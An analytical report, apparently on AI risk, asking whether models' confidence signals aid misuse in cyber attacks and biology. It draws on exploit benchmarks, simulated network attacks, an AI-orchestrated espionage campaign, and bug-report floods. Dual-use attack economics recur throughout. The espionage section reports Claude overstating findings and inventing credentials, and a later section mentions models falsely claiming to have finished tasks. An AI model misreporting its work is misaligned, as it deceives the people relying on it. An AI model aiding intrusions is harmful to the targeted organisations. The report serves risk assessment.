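One explanation is that developers train and grade models in ways that reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a model to a student in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with any chance of being right scores more on average than a blank. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. A developer who tunes for these benchmarks will therefore prefer a model that always guesses to a model with the same knowledge that answers "I don't know" when unsure. The argument has since appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

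Models are often well calibrated after pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. A model that consistently gave its likely outputs too much or too little probability could lower its prediction error by rescaling those probabilities. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good outputs.

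Even a well-calibrated pretrained model makes mistakes on rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The same presumably applies to technical details that appear in only one document.

*KARL* (2026) tested the argument about rewards by training two small open models with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right. Both models stopped abstaining altogether. Several existing methods that reward abstention made the models decline to answer more often but noticeably reduced their accuracy. *KARL*'s new method balanced abstention and accuracy better.

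Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers of t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence target stated in the question. A model that answers with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 only when p is above t. With a target of 90%, for instance, a wrong answer costs nine points. This is the same rule that tells a user whether to test an answer, with t in place of c/V, so a model trained on many stated targets could adapt to whichever threshold a misuser asked for. The reform would make models more trustworthy in ordinary use, and it would also make any harmful answers that got past a model's safeguards easier to sort.

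If models fail to flag their errors mainly because scoring rewards guessing, better scoring should bring out a signal they already have. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for a general audience, says that models can avoid hallucinations by abstaining when they are uncertain. Yona and colleagues, however, suspect that models often lack the information needed to tell their errors from their knowledge. They point out that training models to confess their faults worked for deliberate violations of instructions but not for factual errors. Both explanations could be true, since the signal could be weak and incentives could also hide part of it.

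### Predicting the results of experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict experimental results, using 405 tasks from physics, biology and chemistry studies published after March 2025. The models predicted each outcome from a description of the experiment, with web search turned off so that they could not look up the answer. The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right between 14% and 26% of the time. Human experts, each working in their own subfield, were right about 20% of the time.

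The models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence and how predictable the outcome was without running the experiment. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever ratings they gave. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the outcomes they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. A research team that relied only on the top-rated predictions could raise its accuracy from 20% to 80% using the experts' ratings, but would gain almost nothing using the models' ratings.

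The models were also more likely to be right when the experts considered an outcome predictable. An expert can therefore supply some of the signal that the model lacks, which a novice working alone cannot do. But the rating applies to the question as a whole, so it cannot be used to rank rival predictions for the same experiment.

Giving the models relevant background knowledge raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points but barely changed their stated confidence. A user who supplied such knowledge would thus get slightly better answers, but the model's stated confidence would not show the improvement.

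An earlier study reached a more favourable result. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test in which models and neuroscientists had to tell a study's real abstract from a version with altered results. The models did better than the neuroscientists and were more often right when they were more confident.

The two studies measured different kinds of confidence. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) explains that BrainBench compares a model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, on two versions of an abstract and counts the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The gap between the two perplexities serves as the model's confidence, so this signal is calculated from word probabilities and the model never states it. Choosing between two finished abstracts is also easier than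 predicting a result from a description of the method. The same paper found that models trained on text written backwards did very well on BrainBench too, so a high score may depend more on recognising patterns than on reasoning as a scientist would.

A model's internal probabilities may therefore contain information that its stated ratings leave out. Sehwag and colleagues used stated ratings partly because commercial services usually do not give users the probabilities, so their result describes the signal that most users would see. A better method of measuring confidence might have found a stronger signal.

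Experts' confidence does not always match their accuracy, either. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts judged pieces of social-science research and rated their confidence. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.056, which was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers used the models' probabilities, not the experts' confidence, to choose which judgements to rely on. The strong result for experts in *SciPredict* may depend on the kind of judgement, since predicting a measurement within one's own subfield differs greatly from judging a study's merit.

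### Do people follow the signal?

People adjust their trust to a model's wording, but by default they trust it too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 301 participants in the United States read a model's answers to a series of questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The questions were hard for non-specialists and were chosen so that the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

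In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write explanations in language that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Participants gave higher estimates of accuracy when the wording was more confident. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, their estimates were more accurate overall and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People without specialist knowledge can therefore use a confidence signal if somebody puts it into words.

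These participants only had to state a probability, and they lost nothing if they were wrong. A misuser deciding whether to spend months on a test has more reason to be careful, and might look for a second opinion before believing a confident answer. But in the earlier experiment, one display of uncertainty led people to run fewer checks, which suggests that some users act on a signal as well as notice it. Neither experiment involved an expensive or dangerous check.

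Users can also learn from experience whether to believe a model, but someone who can run only one test must either trust its confidence or judge it by its answers to easier questions. Models tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, so a good record on the easy ones could make such a user too trusting.

A model may still overestimate its performance after doing a task badly. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes a Carnegie Mellon University study that asked people and four chatbots to estimate their scores before and after several tasks. People who did worse than they had predicted usually lowered their estimates afterwards, while the chatbots tended to become more overconfident. In one task, identifying sketches, Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 of 20 right, got fewer than one right on average, and then estimated that it had got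 14.4 right. The researchers collected the data over two years, so some of the models are now very old. A user deciding whether to continue could not rely on such a model's estimate of how well it had done.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to models were still overconfident about their answers, but less so than novices without them. At the same level of stated confidence, those with models scored higher. This does not show that they followed the models' confidence, because better answers would narrow the gap between confidence and score even if the novices ignored any doubt the models expressed.

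### Is calibration weakest where checking is most expensive?

Models may be especially poorly calibrated on laboratory questions because the answers are hard to check. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Jason Wei notes that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task's answers are to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do the task. A Chinese-language summary by NOTA6 (2026), *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, lists his five conditions for an easily checked task: the answer is objectively right or wrong, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely reflects the quality of the answer, and the check gives a graded score. Running a program against a good set of tests meets most of these conditions. A wet-lab experiment may have an objective result, but it is slow and noisy, and few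 laboratories can run thousands at once.

Training a model to be calibrated also requires answers marked right or wrong. Developers can get these cheaply for mathematics and code, but only slowly for laboratory work. If calibration depends on the supply of marked answers, a model's confidence will be least reliable where tests are most expensive, which is also where misusers would most need to rely on it.

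Results from recent training methods support the claim that calibration depends on answers marked right or wrong. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains a model on the difference between its forecast of its own success and the checked outcome. This improved performance and calibration on checkable tasks, including a multi-turn personal-assistant task. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports similar gains in mathematics and code. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) derives confidence targets from a model's own sampled answers and finds that this improved calibration and discrimination across 16 standard benchmarks.

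However, training on checkable tasks does not produce calibration by itself, and can damage it. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied much less from one answer to the next. Its confidence therefore gives a user little help in telling right answers from wrong ones, although the small remaining differences might still rank them. A developer can use easily checked tasks to train calibration, but has to choose to do so.

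The evidence that models are worse at judging laboratory questions is weaker. *SciPredict* is consistent with this, but its tasks were also very hard, and models are usually overconfident on hard questions of any kind. *ConfidenceBench* includes a counterexample. Questions about a book's wording were a major source of overconfidence for the worst-calibrated model, even though anyone with the book can check the answers in seconds.

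METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of advanced AI models, has called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the remark on his blog thezvi, thinks METR based it on few tests. The remark is about what the model can do rather than how well it judges its own answers, and METR may have mentioned verifiable tasks only because it could measure them. Anthropic's finding that the same model is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in biology is more relevant, but it is based on expert graders' impressions and has no matching figure for mathematics or code.

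There are also signs that calibration can develop without easy checks. Pretraining produced good calibration in GPT-4 without anyone marking its answers, and in BrainBench the models' word probabilities tracked which answers were correct in a field where experiments are expensive. Calibration may also carry over from one kind of task to another. The reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested were much better calibrated at predicting lifespans, a task unlike the mathematics and code on which developers usually train such models. Part of that advantage may come from the extra reasoning itself. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.121 at its highest.

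The argument also conflates the developer's cost of checking with the user's. A misuser has to check whether a new answer is right, whereas a developer can train a model on experiments that others have already published. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time preparing their 405 tasks, or about $830 and 18 hours each. This is far more than it costs to check a line of code, but probably much less than it would cost to repeat most of the experiments. Developers could use collections like this to train calibration on laboratory questions without running any new experiments. The published record is biased towards experiments that worked, so a model trained on it might still be overconfident about new experiments.

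A fair test would compare tasks that a model gets right equally often but that differ in how hard the answers are to check. If the model's confidence had the same AUROC on the easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks, the argument would be wrong. The argument would also be weaker if training a model to be calibrated on mathematics and code made its confidence informative on tasks like those in *SciPredict*, because developers could then improve the signal for laboratory work without intending to.

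## Does a model's confidence matter in cyber attacks, where an exploit can be run to see if it works?

A model's confidence adds little to much of the technical work behind a cyber attack, because an attacker can run its answer on a copy of the target software and see whether it works. Confidence matters more once the attack reaches a live system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. It also matters for judgements that no program can check, such as how serious a flaw is. Most current benchmarks test models on copies of software, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model judges its own answers.

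### Why software claims are cheap to check

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program or input that uses it to do something the software should prevent. Anyone can download many widely used programs, and a downloaded copy behaves much like the one running on the target's system. Testing an exploit on the copy often takes seconds, and the result is usually obvious. If the exploit fails, the attacker can restart the copy and try again without anyone else finding out.

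The check can also be very reliable. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that software tools can automatically detect memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. Anthropic had sent the developers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and all of them were real. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false reports could still be 2 or 3%, but a check with that rate would still be far more reliable than the programming tests that Stroebl and colleagues studied.

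The model can run these checks itself. In a typical run, according to Carlini and colleagues, it reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to confirm or reject the guess, and repeats until it has a bug to report or concludes there is none. It could discard ten wrong guesses and report only the eleventh. So a model whose initial guesses are badly calibrated can still produce a reliable report.

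Searching for a flaw can be expensive even when each result is easy to check. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, at a total cost of just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but they could not know in advance which run that would be.

Each run costs about $20 and has a one in a thousand chance of finding that flaw. If we ignore the several dozen other findings from the same runs, searching without any signal is profitable only if the flaw is worth more than $20,000. An attacker who valued it at $100,000 would search anyway, and a signal that picked out the right run would only save money. One who valued it at $10,000 would not search without the signal. A model's confidence can therefore matter when right answers are rare enough, even though each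 test is cheap.

### What the exploit benchmarks measure

The table's results for Claude Mythos 5.1 come from Anthropic's system card and are for the model with its safeguards off. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the ExploitGym score comes from thezvi and the rediscovery score comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

| Test | Task | Model | Result |
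|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into a working exploit | Mythos 5.1 | 245 of 250 trials |
| ExploitBench | Write exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Mythos 5.1 | Full exploit in 222 of 410 runs |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find and exploit flaws in open-source software without hints | Mythos 5.1 | At least a crash in 78.7% of trials; top grade on 17 targets |
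| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws in a wide range of software into working exploits | Mythos 5.2 | 341 of 869 tasks |
| CVE Rediscovery | Find flaws that others have already published | Mythos 5.2 | 89.6% of 1,829 flaws |

None of these scores takes the model's confidence into account. An exploit passes the Firefox test if it copies a secret to another directory, which is easy to check. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 98% of the time, so there were almost no failures for a confidence signal to identify. In Murphy's terms, the uncertainty is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, and the resolution can't exceed that. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts on the same flaws. The test starts from known crashes and omits some of the browser's defences, so exploits would presumably succeed less often against a complete browser.

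In ExploitBench, 54% of runs succeeded, so there are many successes and failures to tell apart. But a program grades each run, and an attacker with a similar program would need the model's confidence only to stop hopeless runs early.

In half the runs, the testing software told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early without a full exploit. The model reached an average of 12.61 out of 16 intermediate goals in those runs, compared with 11.80 in the others. Apparently, the model sometimes misjudged when to stop, either giving up while it could still make progress or wrongly thinking it had finished.

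The OSS-Fuzz results show that using a flaw is much harder than finding one. Mythos 5.1 produced at least a crash about as often as Mythos 5, but took control of the program on only 17 targets, from about 830 starting points. An automatic check can confirm that a crash is real without showing whether it is useful to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that might have looked harmless from the source code because of a standard defence. They had to attempt an exploit to discover that the defence did not apply.

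A model that could pick out the useful flaws in advance would save some of that work. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux flaws and asked which might be exploitable. It chose 40, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. Without comparable attempts on the other 60, we can't tell how well it picked out the useful ones.

ExploitGym counts only exploits that use the assigned flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier round Mythos Preview succeeded on 226 tasks but used the assigned flaw on only 157. The official score therefore understates the model's success for an attacker, who would not care which flaw worked. A low score also partly reflects the tasks, since thezvi notes that some have no solution.

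The rediscovery score is the share of known flaws that the model found, regardless of how many false reports it made. Mythos 5.2 found about 1,640 flaws, for a score of 89.6%. If it also made 200 false reports, nearly nine in ten of its reports were right. If it made 15,000, only about one in ten was, yet the score would be the same. The difference would matter greatly to anyone checking the reports by hand. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a model may do well on known flaws because it has memorized them.

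### A network with nobody defending it

An attack on an organisation usually involves many steps across many machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, to test whether models can carry out such an attack. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps per run. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

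The models got further when AISI let them process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Part of that gain presumably comes from trying something, seeing it fail and trying something else. The results measure how often the models succeed, which doesn't show whether they are well calibrated.

An attacker who can start again after a failed run may not need to know which run will work. If the runs are independent, the test-budget formula gives an 88% chance of at least one success in six runs at a 30% success rate, and a 94% chance in three runs at a 60% rate.

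AISI points out that its test network is an easier target than many real ones. Nobody defends it, there are no penalties for setting off alerts, and the model starts each run with access to the network. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system, and is developing tests with active defences.

### When a failed attempt has consequences

On a defended network, a failed attempt can end the whole operation, so the risk of detection becomes part of the cost of every test. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until they either succeed or get caught. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure ends the operation with probability d, the chance of eventual success is

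s / (s + (1 − s)d)

The table uses invented figures to compare an attacker who succeeds in 30% of his attempts with one who uses the model's confidence to skip unpromising attempts and so succeeds in 60% of those he makes.

| Share of failures that end the operation | Eventual success at 30% per attempt | Eventual success at 60% per attempt | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
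| 10% | 81% | 94% | 13 |
| 50% | 46% | 75% | 29 |
| 100% | 30% | 60% | 30 |

Better monitoring makes attackers less likely to succeed whether or not they use the model's confidence, but it increases the advantage of using it. That advantage depends on the model judging its chances of success on a network it has mostly never seen.

An attacker can copy a program but usually can't copy an organisation's network, with its own settings, accounts and security software. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives two examples of a model overrating a flaw because the source code didn't show who would have access to what in a real installation. Mythos Preview rated a flaw in the program Temporal Server as critical, but the program's maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to use it. The model also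 rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO as critical, and the maintainers settled on medium for a similar reason.

Some attacks allow only one attempt. Cheng and colleagues note that this is why reliability is often critical in exploits that people buy and sell. An exploit that works 30% of the time is good enough on a copy of the target, where the attacker can repeat it, but it fails 70% of the time on a target that allows one try. Benchmarks that allow retries don't measure how reliably an exploit works on a single attempt. One of Cheng and colleagues' tests, which simulates thefts from programs that manage cryptocurrency, scores the best of eight attempts.

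They also describe a case in which Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a flaw where the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. An attacker could check that reliability by running the exploit on a copy of the target, without relying on the model's assessment. The attacker would still not know whether the real target differed from the copy.

Attacks on industrial plant combine these difficulties. AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system, as The Decoder explains. Mythos Preview never completed the simulation in AISI's first tests, but the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 runs. But a simulation can't establish how the machinery and staff at a particular site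 would respond. Few attackers could build a copy of the site to find out, and a failed attempt on the real one might shut it down or start an investigation.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

At least one group of real attackers has had to deal with a model's false claims. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports some scepticism about that estimate.

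Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If Claude had reliably marked its doubtful claims, the operators could have checked only those.

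The checking may not have taken long. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw and using it to break in, while an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked on a stolen database for 2 to 6 hours, and an operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to take. These times cover routine review and approval, so they don't show how much effort the false claims wasted. Anthropic also doesn't link any failed intrusion to a false claim. The campaign is good evidence that unmarked errors create extra work for skilled attackers, but much weaker evidence that these errors prevent attacks.

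The operators left most of the work to Claude, but they themselves approved the move from reconnaissance to active attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. At several of these points, acting on a wrong answer could alert the target, although the operators may simply have wanted control over the most sensitive steps.

Anthropic noticed the campaign because of its sustained activity, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. Any check the operators ran through Claude added to the activity Anthropic could see. Someone who ran an open model on their own computers would avoid being noticed by the model's developer, but the target could still notice them.

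The campaign is now a year old, and newer models may make fewer false claims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task. Anthropic nevertheless places Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 in Tier 1, the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, where a model still needs human input to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model could conduct operations entirely on its own, develop novel offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access.

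Neither definition mentions how well a model can tell which of its results are right, whereas CB-2 explicitly includes verification. But a model that mistakes useless credentials for working ones would struggle to run an operation without human help, so better calibration could help move a model towards Tier 2. thezvi asks what test result would have persuaded Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had reached that tier.

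### What false reports cost defenders

Defenders use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, but someone then has to read the reports. The developers of curl, a free tool for transferring data, used to pay people who reported vulnerabilities. AI made it easy to send plausible but wrong reports. In January 2026, ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reported that curl had received seven submissions within sixteen hours.

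Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, tried making people declare whether they had used AI, banning those who did, and shaming them publicly. None of this stopped the reports, according to LWN, and the project ended its rewards at the end of that month. Stenberg also said that every report was labelled critical, so the label had no resolution and could not help him decide which to read first.

By April the reports had become much better, but there were also more of them. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15 to 16% now describe a real vulnerability, about the same share as before AI, and that many more of the others now describe a genuine bug. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when they had already arrived more than twice as fast as in earlier years. This implies that the maintainers receive over four times as many reports as they did before 2025, both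 of real vulnerabilities and of things that turn out not to be vulnerabilities. Developers from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

A trustworthy confidence score would let maintainers start with the most promising reports. Attackers need it less, because they can run candidate exploits on a copy of the software and need only one that works. Maintainers can run them too, but they still have to decide whether the behaviour is a security problem and write a fix. Better calibration may therefore help defenders more than attackers in finding flaws in software that anyone can copy.

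Anyone deciding which flaw to deal with first can use a model's severity rating as a confidence signal, though it is not a probability. Carlini and colleagues had outside experts review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. The experts gave the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. If they saw the model's rating before giving their own, it may have influenced them.

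Later reviews agreed less with the model's severity ratings. In Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing, its programme to find and fix flaws in important software, reviewers checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Help Net Security reports on 27 flaws that had received official identifiers. Independent scores and the maintainers' ratings differed from the model's on 14 of these, and the model had overstated the severity of 13 of those 14. Only one of the eight flaws it rated critical kept that rating. Echo, which sells software security, compiled those figures, but Anthropic's larger review also found that the model often overrated its findings. Anyone who used the model's ratings to decide which flaws to fix or exploit first would spend time on some that were less serious than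 rated.

It is also unclear what share of all the findings are real. By late May 2026 the model had produced 23,019 candidate findings. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 90.8% of the ones they reviewed. Echo cautions that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, so a smaller share of the other 21,119 may be real.

VulnCheck, a security company, questions Anthropic's later figure of 91.4%, citing the model's results on curl. The model reported five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", a label that Stenberg found "a little amusing" in a post quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. One was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false. If nine in ten findings were real in every project, and errors were independent, about one batch of five in 2,000 would be this bad. VulnCheck did not pick curl at random, but the gap suggests that the model's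 accuracy differs between projects. Accuracy may be lower in code that many people have already searched, because fewer real flaws remain to be found, and a reader could not have told this from the label "confirmed".

### Which parts of an operation are cheap to check?

Some claims are hard to check even on a copy of the software. Logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in people it should keep out, don't make a program crash, so somebody has to know what the program is supposed to allow to recognise one. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could identify many such flaws, but the nearly perfect check they had for memory errors didn't work for these. A model's confidence is more useful for logic flaws, because checking them takes judgement as well as computing time.

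Trying a stolen credential takes seconds and shows clearly whether it works, but on a live system the attempt may leave a trace. The risk of trying it therefore depends almost entirely on how closely the defenders are watching. Once the attacker has stolen data, judging whether it is valuable carries no further risk of detection, but a person has to read it because no program can make that judgment.

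The table sorts the stages of an operation by the cost of checking the model's answers. The last column is inferred from these costs, because no published test has measured how much a model's confidence helps at each stage.

| Part of the operation | Cost of a check | What reliable confidence would add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding memory errors in software that the attacker can copy | Very low | Some saved computing time |
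| Building an exploit for that software | Low, though it may take hours of computing | More saved time, which matters most to attackers with little money |
| Finding logic flaws | Moderate, because someone must judge what the software should allow | Fewer false leads |
| Trying exploits or credentials on a live network | Low if nobody is watching, high if defenders are alert | Fewer failures for the defenders to notice |
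| Judging the value of stolen data | Moderate, because someone must read it | Less reading |
| Attacking a target that allows one attempt, or physical plant | Very high, because a realistic test may be impossible | A better decision about whether to go ahead |

An attack on a well-defended organisation has to get through some stages where the attacker can easily check a model's answers and some live stages where checking is harder. The benchmarks suggest that models are quickly becoming reliable at the easily checked stages. If so, the live stages will increasingly determine whether an attack succeeds, and a model's confidence could matter more to attackers than it does now.

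## How far do unflagged errors hold back misuse of biology?

Models still make mistakes in biology that they don't flag, which is one reason Anthropic judges that its strongest models can't replace the rare experts needed for a novel biological weapon. Experts often catch such mistakes, while people with less training are more likely to build on them. In two trials, models from 2025 greatly improved novices' answers to written and coding tasks in biology but made little measurable difference to their laboratory work. The time and effort needed to check a model's advice may account for part of that gap, but neither trial can show how much.

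### What Anthropic's testers found

Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below its CB-2 threshold in September 2026, citing four weaknesses: the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreported what published papers had found, and had "poor technical calibration".

Anthropic uses "calibration" more loosely here than statisticians do. The term covers ordinary overconfidence, where the model gave estimates without hedging, as well as misjudging how much detail a laboratory plan needs and proposing plans that ignore limits on space or staff. Anthropic doesn't report a calibration error or an AUROC for any of these, so the finding rests on what the testers noticed.

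The model's first plans were too optimistic, and it reassured users that practical obstacles would not matter. It readily revised its plans when challenged. Some of its figures were guesses, and some calculations were wrong by a factor of ten. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others tended to carry them into later work.

The model may be willing to revise because it had grounds for doubt from the start and didn't mention them, or because it gives way to any challenge. Anthropic doesn't say how often the model abandoned a sound plan when a user objected. If it did so as often as it corrected a bad one, the user couldn't tell from a change of mind which plans were sound.

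Anthropic adds that the model misses how errors compound over a project with many steps, where the difference between users can become large. In the earlier ten-step plan, the model gets each step right 90% of the time. If it flags nothing, a specialist who spots and repairs four in five errors ends up with a sound plan 82% of the time, compared with 43% for a novice who repairs one in five.

Now suppose that the model flags four in five of its errors, that both users can repair whatever it flags, and that they spot the remaining errors at the same rates as before. The novice's figure rises to 85% and the specialist's to 96%. These rates are invented, and a novice often can't repair a flagged error. But the calculation shows how better calibration could help less-trained users most, by partly replacing the ability to spot mistakes.

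As models have come to make fewer errors, some of the remaining ones have also become harder to check. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 almost never invents a citation, which a reader could expose in seconds by looking for the paper. But it occasionally cites a real paper and misstates the conclusions, which takes some knowledge of the field to notice.

Other results suggest that the errors were a smaller obstacle. Anthropic asked its own STEM Fellows to try designing a harmful agent with the model's help, and the fellows said the model criticized weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad. This is a useful form of resolution, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding that the model extends whatever framing a user supplies. The fellows also said they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. Their plans still had large gaps, and reviewers rated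 the plans only marginally feasible.

Anthropic also ran a defensive planning exercise with Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with doctorates worked with experts in using language models, and each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

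The specialists' remaining advantage came from spotting small technical problems, such as a trade-off between several resistance genes, which the model had not flagged. Unflagged errors therefore set the other teams back only slightly. But the exercise involved only five teams and was done on paper, so nobody had to make the plans work. In a laboratory, an error that lost a team one mark from a grader could delay it by months.

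Most of the red teamers used an earlier version of the model without its usual safety training. Anthropic suspects that version's weaknesses were somewhat worse, which it says modestly lowers its confidence in the assessment, though it readily found similar weaknesses in the finished model. It also found that better prompts and supporting software partly corrected the failures, but the model still lacked new ideas and had gaps in its knowledge. Poor calibration may therefore be a less durable barrier to misuse than the model's other weaknesses.

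### Have newer models improved?

Earlier models were also overconfident. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 continues to show some of their calibration gaps in open-ended scientific reasoning. The weaknesses Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5 were poor ideas and poor strategic judgement, which included overoptimistic plans. For Mythos 5.1, it added misreported literature and poor technical calibration. The newer model was not necessarily worse, because the testers may have looked more closely or used a version that exaggerated the problem. Biology experts who had tried both models rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1 as equal to or lower than that from Mythos 5.

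Mythos 5.2, which followed in November 2026, had related problems. thezvi quotes Anthropic as finding "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that had only a shallow connection to the problem, overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was, and misjudged which technical details were important. The last weakness matters most for verification, because a user who can check only a few details needs to know which ones to check.

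The same exercise suggests that models are producing plans faster without making them much easier to carry out. Graders estimated that reproducing a team's submission without the model would take 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Yet no submission to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Someone who wanted to act on such a plan would have more to check and still could not expect it to work. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision to keep the model below CB-2.

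Most people can't ask this model such questions. According to Help Net Security, its public version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and returns an answer from the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks biology requests about 40% less often than Fable 5.1 did, and that its safeguards are as robust as before. A misuser who could not get past the blocks would have to use Opus 5, which also has problems of judgement.

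*Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's summary of that model's system card, reports that Anthropic found the model weaker in biology because it spent effort on unproductive checks of its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks, which made its solutions too elaborate. Thezvi doesn't say why the checks achieved so little. One possible reason is that a model may have only its own reasoning to check a biology answer against, whereas in cyber work it can often run a program.

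All of these findings come from Anthropic's accounts of its own models, so they don't show whether models from OpenAI or Google make the same mistakes, or make them as often.

### When somebody asks for a probability

A model that writes overconfident plans can still have useful information about biology. In an automated test, Anthropic and the company Dyno Therapeutics measured how well models predict unpublished laboratory results. The model received 1,000 altered versions of the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and gave a probability that each would assemble correctly. Dyno scored the probabilities with the AUROC, a measure of ranking. Mythos 5.1 ranked the shells better than a standard protein model used without adjustment, even when Mythos 5.1 had no protein model or training examples to draw on.

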